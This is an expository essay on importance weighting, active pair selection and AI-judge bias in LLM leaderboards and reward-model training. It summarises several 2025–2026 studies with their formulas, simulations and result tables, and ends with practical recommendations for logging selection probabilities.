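Even large leaderboards can have too few votes to rank models precisely. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the confidence set for the top model's rank ran from 1 to 29. They propose adding an AI judge's predictions to the weighted human votes.

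Let g be one vote's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood. It is the observed preference minus the predicted probability, added for one model and subtracted for the other. With human votes alone, the weighted scores are those at which the average of g/π is zero, where π is the recorded selection probability. Sargent and colleagues instead solve

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\lambda_a\,g(\tilde x_i,a,f_a)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g(x_t,A_t,y_t)-\lambda_{A_t}\,g(x_t,A_t,f_{A_t})}{\pi_t(A_t)}=0,$$

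where f_a is the judge's predicted preference for pair a and the N prompts x̃ have no human votes. The first sum relies on the judge, and the second uses human votes to correct the judge's errors. Zrnic and Candès built their estimate of an average in the same way. The factors λ control how much the judge counts, and the method sets them to minimise the variance, so it largely ignores a judge that predicts badly.

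One of their simulations shows how a misspecified ranking can depend on the choice of pairs. Four models have average strengths of 2, 1, −1 and −2, but the strongest model's advantage varies greatly from prompt to prompt. Although it beats the second strongest about 56 per cent of the time, the second strongest does better against the two weak models and has a higher average win rate, 69 per cent compared with 66 per cent. When all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are therefore 0.54 for the strongest model and 0.63 for the second strongest.

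In that simulation, nine votes in ten compare the two models currently in the lead, and the rest compare random pairs. An unweighted fit to these votes would match the 56 per cent almost exactly and rank the strongest model first, no matter how many votes were collected. Weighting the votes recovers the ranking that the fit would give if all pairs were equally common.

A larger simulation used real prompts and responses from ten language models, with a reward model standing in for voters. Each of 1,000 trials collected 10,000 votes under one of four selection rules. Sargent and colleagues then calculated 90 per cent confidence intervals for all 45 differences between scores and reported how often the least reliable interval contained the true value:

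| Selection rule | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly pairs among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly pairs with similar scores | 50% | 87% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| A version of Arena's 2025 rule, favouring high-scoring models | 72% | 88% |

Weights made no difference under the 2024 rule because that rule spreads votes almost evenly. In the simulated version, Σ̂_a is p(1 − p), where p is the pair's estimated win rate. With equal numbers of votes, an evenly matched pair is 1.7 times as likely to be picked as a pair that splits 90 to 10. But a pair with four times as many votes is about one-eighth as likely to be picked, so in the long run the evenly matched pair gets only about 23 per cent more votes than the other.

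The rule that favours the top five models requires weights, but they are so uneven that 10,000 votes have an effective sample size of about 1,300. The ten pairs among those models receive about 92 per cent of the votes and have weights of about 0.24, while every other pair has a weight of 10. Adding the judge's predictions cut the mean squared error of the scores by 36 per cent under this rule.

Active selection can still be worthwhile despite this drawback if it suits the question. With 10,000 votes, random pairs identified the best of the ten models with confidence in 38 per cent of trials. A rule that concentrated on models still in contention did so in 52 per cent of trials with weights, and in 74 per cent with weights and the judge.

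The method needs a minimum selection probability for every pair. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's selection probability shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can converge at the usual rate, as long as human votes contain some randomness. A good judge can lower the minimum needed for a given precision, but some minimum is still necessary.

### What weights would look like for a reward model

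Consider the procedure of Melikidze and colleagues, who generate 30 responses to each prompt and label one of the 435 possible pairs. If the target is all pairs for all prompts, the weight of a labelled pair is

$$w=\frac{1}{435\,q},$$

where q is the probability of picking that pair for that prompt. These simple weights are unbiased for a fixed reward model, with no need for LURE's adjustment, because each prompt supplies exactly one pair and the choice removes nothing from other prompts' candidates. If the learner also chose which prompts to use, the LURE weight for the prompt would multiply this one.

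The variance can be severe. Suppose the learner picks its top-ranked pair 80 per cent of the time and a random pair otherwise. The top-ranked pair gets a weight of about 0.003, while every other pair gets a weight of 5. With 10,000 labels, the effective sample size is about 2,000, almost exactly the number of random picks. The weighted fit would give almost no weight to the comparisons the learner had chosen for their usefulness, so the developers would have done about as well buying 2,000 random ones.

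A leaderboard avoids the worst of this problem because it compares the same few pairs of models repeatedly. Weighting would be useful for a reward model only if the selection rule spread its probability over many pairs, or if the correction were much weaker than full weighting.

### Weighting towards the current language model

Ackermann and colleagues used importance weights for a different purpose, to adapt a reward model to the current language model's responses without collecting new labels. Their weight for a comparison of responses a and b to prompt x is

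$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b\mid x)},$$

where π is the probability that the language model gives to a response. The annotators' preferences cancel out of the ratio because people would judge the same pair in the same way at either time.

Long responses make this ratio extreme. In the chatbot experiments, each response had up to 106 tokens (words or parts of words). If the new model gave every token in two such responses a 10 per cent higher probability, the pair's weight would be about 600 million.

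Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into 1.02. They also calculated the ratio of the new model to a mixture of 90 per cent old model and 10 per cent new, which caps the ratio at 10 and the flattened weight at 1.002. A pair would have to become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely for its weight to fall to about 0.9, so the weights in their language-model experiments were almost uniform.

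Their method trains a reward model, optimises the language model against it, then retrains the reward model with new weights and repeats. A large reward model supplied the labels and judged the final responses against reference answers:

| Task and language model | Win rate, standard method | Win rate, three weighted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
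| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the weights may have contributed little to them. Each new round also changes the penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model. The standard method always uses the original model as the reference, whereas this method uses the latest one. In a comparison with one run per method, the standard method won 59.6 per cent of the time. Moving the reference while keeping the first reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6 per cent. That 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points in the main experiment. A third round of the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

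The ablation did not include a reward model retrained without weights, so it did not isolate their effect. Varying the power from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0 and 74.4 per cent with no clear trend, so stronger weights had no visible benefit.

Full weights did work in a small demonstration where each "response" was a pair of numbers and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The standard method stopped improving, while three rounds with weights produced a policy close to the best possible one. This matches other experiments, where weights helped models too simple to fit the whole population.

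The labels in these experiments came from ordinary sampling rather than active selection, so the weights corrected only for the change in the language model. If developers had also selected pairs from the old responses with probability s(x, a, b), the full correction would be w/s. Its variance would come from both the extreme ratios of long responses and any unevenness in s.

### Selection and biased AI judges

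Many active learning experiments use an AI judge in place of human annotators. The judge's errors can be harmless on average over a random sample of comparisons and harmful on a selected one. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, derive the size of the problem for a reward that is linear in fixed features. Let δ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the human probability, and let X be the difference in features. The judge's errors push the fitted reward away from the human one in proportion to the average of δX. Under selection this average becomes

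$$b_{\text{selected}}=b_{\text{reference}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[(\omega-1)\,\delta X\big],$$

where ω is how many times more common a comparison is among the selected ones than in the reference sample.

Suppose that half of the reference comparisons concern code and half concern conversation, and that one response in each comparison is always one unit longer than the other. The judge prefers the longer response 10 percentage points too often on code and 10 points too rarely in conversation, so its errors cancel on average. If an active learner takes 80 per cent of its labels from code, the average error becomes 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the reward model gives too much weight to length. More labels from the same judge in the same proportions would not remove this bias.

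Importance weights of 1/ω would rebalance the judge's errors only if those errors were balanced in the reference sample. Du and colleagues model the errors instead. They write the judge's log odds as X·θ + W·a, where θ determines the human reward, W contains features describing the judge's deviations, and a is how strongly each feature counts. Human labels depend on θ alone, so a trusted set of them helps separate X·θ from W·a.

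The selection rule takes this separation into account. If W tends to change together with X, a judge's answer could reflect either the human reward or the judge's bias, and the comparison says less about θ than it seems to. The information left about θ is

$$I_{\text{eff}}=A-C\,D^{-1}C^{\top},$$

where A is the apparent information about θ, D is the information about a, and C measures their overlap. The rule also gives priority to errors in θ that would change the behaviour of a language model optimised against the reward.

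On Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges and 15 labelling budgets, this rule reduced the average regret by 29.1 per cent compared with a rule that maximised the apparent information A. Regret here is an estimate of how much worse a language model does when optimised against the learned reward instead of the human one. Both rules used the same joint model of humans and judges for the final fit, so the reduction reflects the choice of comparisons, not the modelling of the judge's bias. Neither rule used importance weights. Du and colleagues prove that mistakes in the learned features W can reverse the advantage.

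### Active and random choice of comparisons

Active learning needs a correction only if it beats random selection in the first place, because random comparisons have no active learning bias. Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons chosen by different rules, always with the ordinary unweighted loss, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The untrained base model scored 0.290:

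| Selection rule | Pair it looks for | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 |
| DRTS | One response likely to be good and one likely to be bad | 0.312 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain preference | 0.297 |
| Random | Any pair | 0.278 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe favourite and its strongest rival | 0.230 |
| DTS | Two responses likely to be the best | 0.224 |

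With differences below 0.02 treated as insignificant, two of these active rules beat random selection, two did worse, and InfoMax was about the same. Reward models trained on 40,000 actively chosen comparisons matched those trained without active selection on the full set of about 60,000, using about a third fewer comparisons.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor results of DTS and MaxMinLCB to comparisons between two strong responses, which give a weak and noisy signal. Another possible cause is that these rules rarely select weak responses for labeling, so the reward model must extrapolate to score them. Weights could help correct for the shortage of weak responses but would not make near-ties less noisy. DTS chooses pairs using random draws from its current posterior, so one could estimate the selection probabilities by repeating the draws many times, then refit the reward model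 with weights. This test is impossible for DeltaUCB and InfoMax because they always take the top-scoring pair.

One fixed rule paired a very small Qwen model with a large one and always counted the large model's response as better. Training a reward model on these pairs gave the smallest gain on RewardBench 2, at 0.100. The same data gave the best average results when Melikidze and colleagues used it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Comparisons that are good for training a language model can therefore be poor for training a reward model. Weighting could not correct this dataset, because every pair from other models had a selection probability of zero.

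*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also fits its reward without weights, and its theory assumes that the model class contains the true reward. At each step, its practical rule picks the comparison with the largest value of

$$D(z)-|\hat\theta^{\top}z|,$$

where D is the width of the uncertainty about the reward difference and the second term is the size of the predicted difference. A comparison scores highly if its winner is still in doubt and the doubt is large. On a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the rule was consistently more accurate on held-out comparisons than random selection and four other active rules, over 50 runs with different splits of the data.

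*Reviving The Classics* (2025) likewise treats the choice of comparisons as a classical experimental design problem. It benchmarks eight scoring rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

The advantage over random selection can disappear when the responses come from the language model being trained. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO, where the language model keeps producing new responses and learns from preferences between them. Their rule chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Across four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, this rule gave little or no improvement in win rates over random selection. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random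 selection.

The one clear exception was Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness. With random pairs it sometimes collapsed and lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on general benchmarks under two of the judges, but with active selection it stayed within half a point of its starting score. The benefit was much smaller for stronger models, and it did not lead to meaningful gains in win rate.

Both the rule in that study and DeltaUCB favour pairs with a large gap in reward, so this alone cannot explain why their results differ. The difference more likely comes from the candidate responses. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 language models of very different ability, where the choice of pair matters a great deal. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are already suitable for training it, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve.

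All three of these studies with known losses used unweighted training, so they show that active selection can work without a correction. They do not show whether weights would have improved the successful selection rules or made the unsuccessful ones work.

### Do the explanations for neural networks carry over?

Importance weights may fail to help neural networks because overfitting cancels the bias they are meant to correct, because they add variance, or because they lose their influence during long training. A reward model trained for only a few passes, as BERT usually is, would stop training while the weights still affected it.

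Noisy labels also help preserve the influence of importance weights. When annotators split 60 to 40, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.67. A reward model that has not memorised its labels must fit a compromise between annotators who disagree, and the weights affect that compromise.

How much variance weighting adds depends on which comparisons the learner tends to select, because some labels are noisier than others. A label's variance is 0.25 when annotators split evenly on a comparison but only 0.09 when they split 90 to 10. A learner that mostly selects near-ties gives large weights to the clear comparisons it rarely selects, whose labels are relatively reliable. A learner that mostly selects large gaps gives its largest weights to near-ties, where a single annotator's answer is almost random. Weighting should therefore suit the near-tie rule of *Towards Optimality in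 Active Preference Learning* better than the gap-seeking rules of Melikidze and colleagues, though either would first have to be made random enough to weight.

Pretrained features matter because they determine how flexible the trainable part is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* kept the language model fixed in its tests on real preference data and trained only a linear function of its features. With many more comparisons than features, this function usually cannot fit every label, so it is more like the straight line fitted to a curve than the image networks of Farquhar and colleagues. Active selection without weighting still beat random selection on randomly held-out comparisons, so at those label budgets its benefit exceeded the harm from any bias caused by uneven selection. This could change with more labels.

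The case for weights is weaker when training adjusts the whole network, because the reward model can then fit the chosen comparisons with less distortion elsewhere. Weights are most likely to help when the reward model is a linear function on fixed features, there are many noisy labels, and selection is moderately uneven.

### Practical steps

Recording selection probabilities while collecting labels takes little effort and lets developers apply weights later. Each comparison's record should contain the full list of candidate responses, the probability of picking the labelled pair, and, if the learner also chose the prompt, the probability of picking that prompt. If the responses come from a language model in training, the record should also contain the probabilities the model assigned to them, which the method of Ackermann and colleagues requires.

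The selection rule also needs some randomness. One simple way to add it is to pick a random prompt and a random pair for, say, 20 per cent of labels and use the acquisition function to choose the rest, ideally by sampling in proportion to its scores rather than taking the top one. The random picks give every pair a minimum probability of being selected. If the records show which labels came from random picks, developers can reserve half of those as a test set and train on the other half along with the active picks. The selection probabilities for the training labels then have to reflect the smaller random share. Prompts in the test set should stay out of training altogether, so that a model can't score better by remembering them.

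If an AI judge supplies most of the labels, people should label the reserved comparisons. If the judge labeled those too, a reward model that had learned the errors Du and colleagues describe would still score well.

Developers can decide whether to use weights by training several reward models on the same chosen comparisons and testing the models against each other. One would have no weights, one would have full weights, and one would have weights raised to an intermediate power such as one half. Scaling each set of weights to average 1 keeps them from also changing the size of the training steps. Training another reward model on an equal number of random comparisons would show whether active selection was worthwhile, but it requires more labels.

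The test set has to be large enough to distinguish the candidates. If two reward models disagree about the winner in 10 per cent of comparisons, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1 percentage point on 1,000 test comparisons and half a point on 4,000. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, since runs of the same method can differ by more than the effect of the weights. The logistic loss on the same comparisons is also worth reporting, because accuracy can miss a change in the reward model's confidence.
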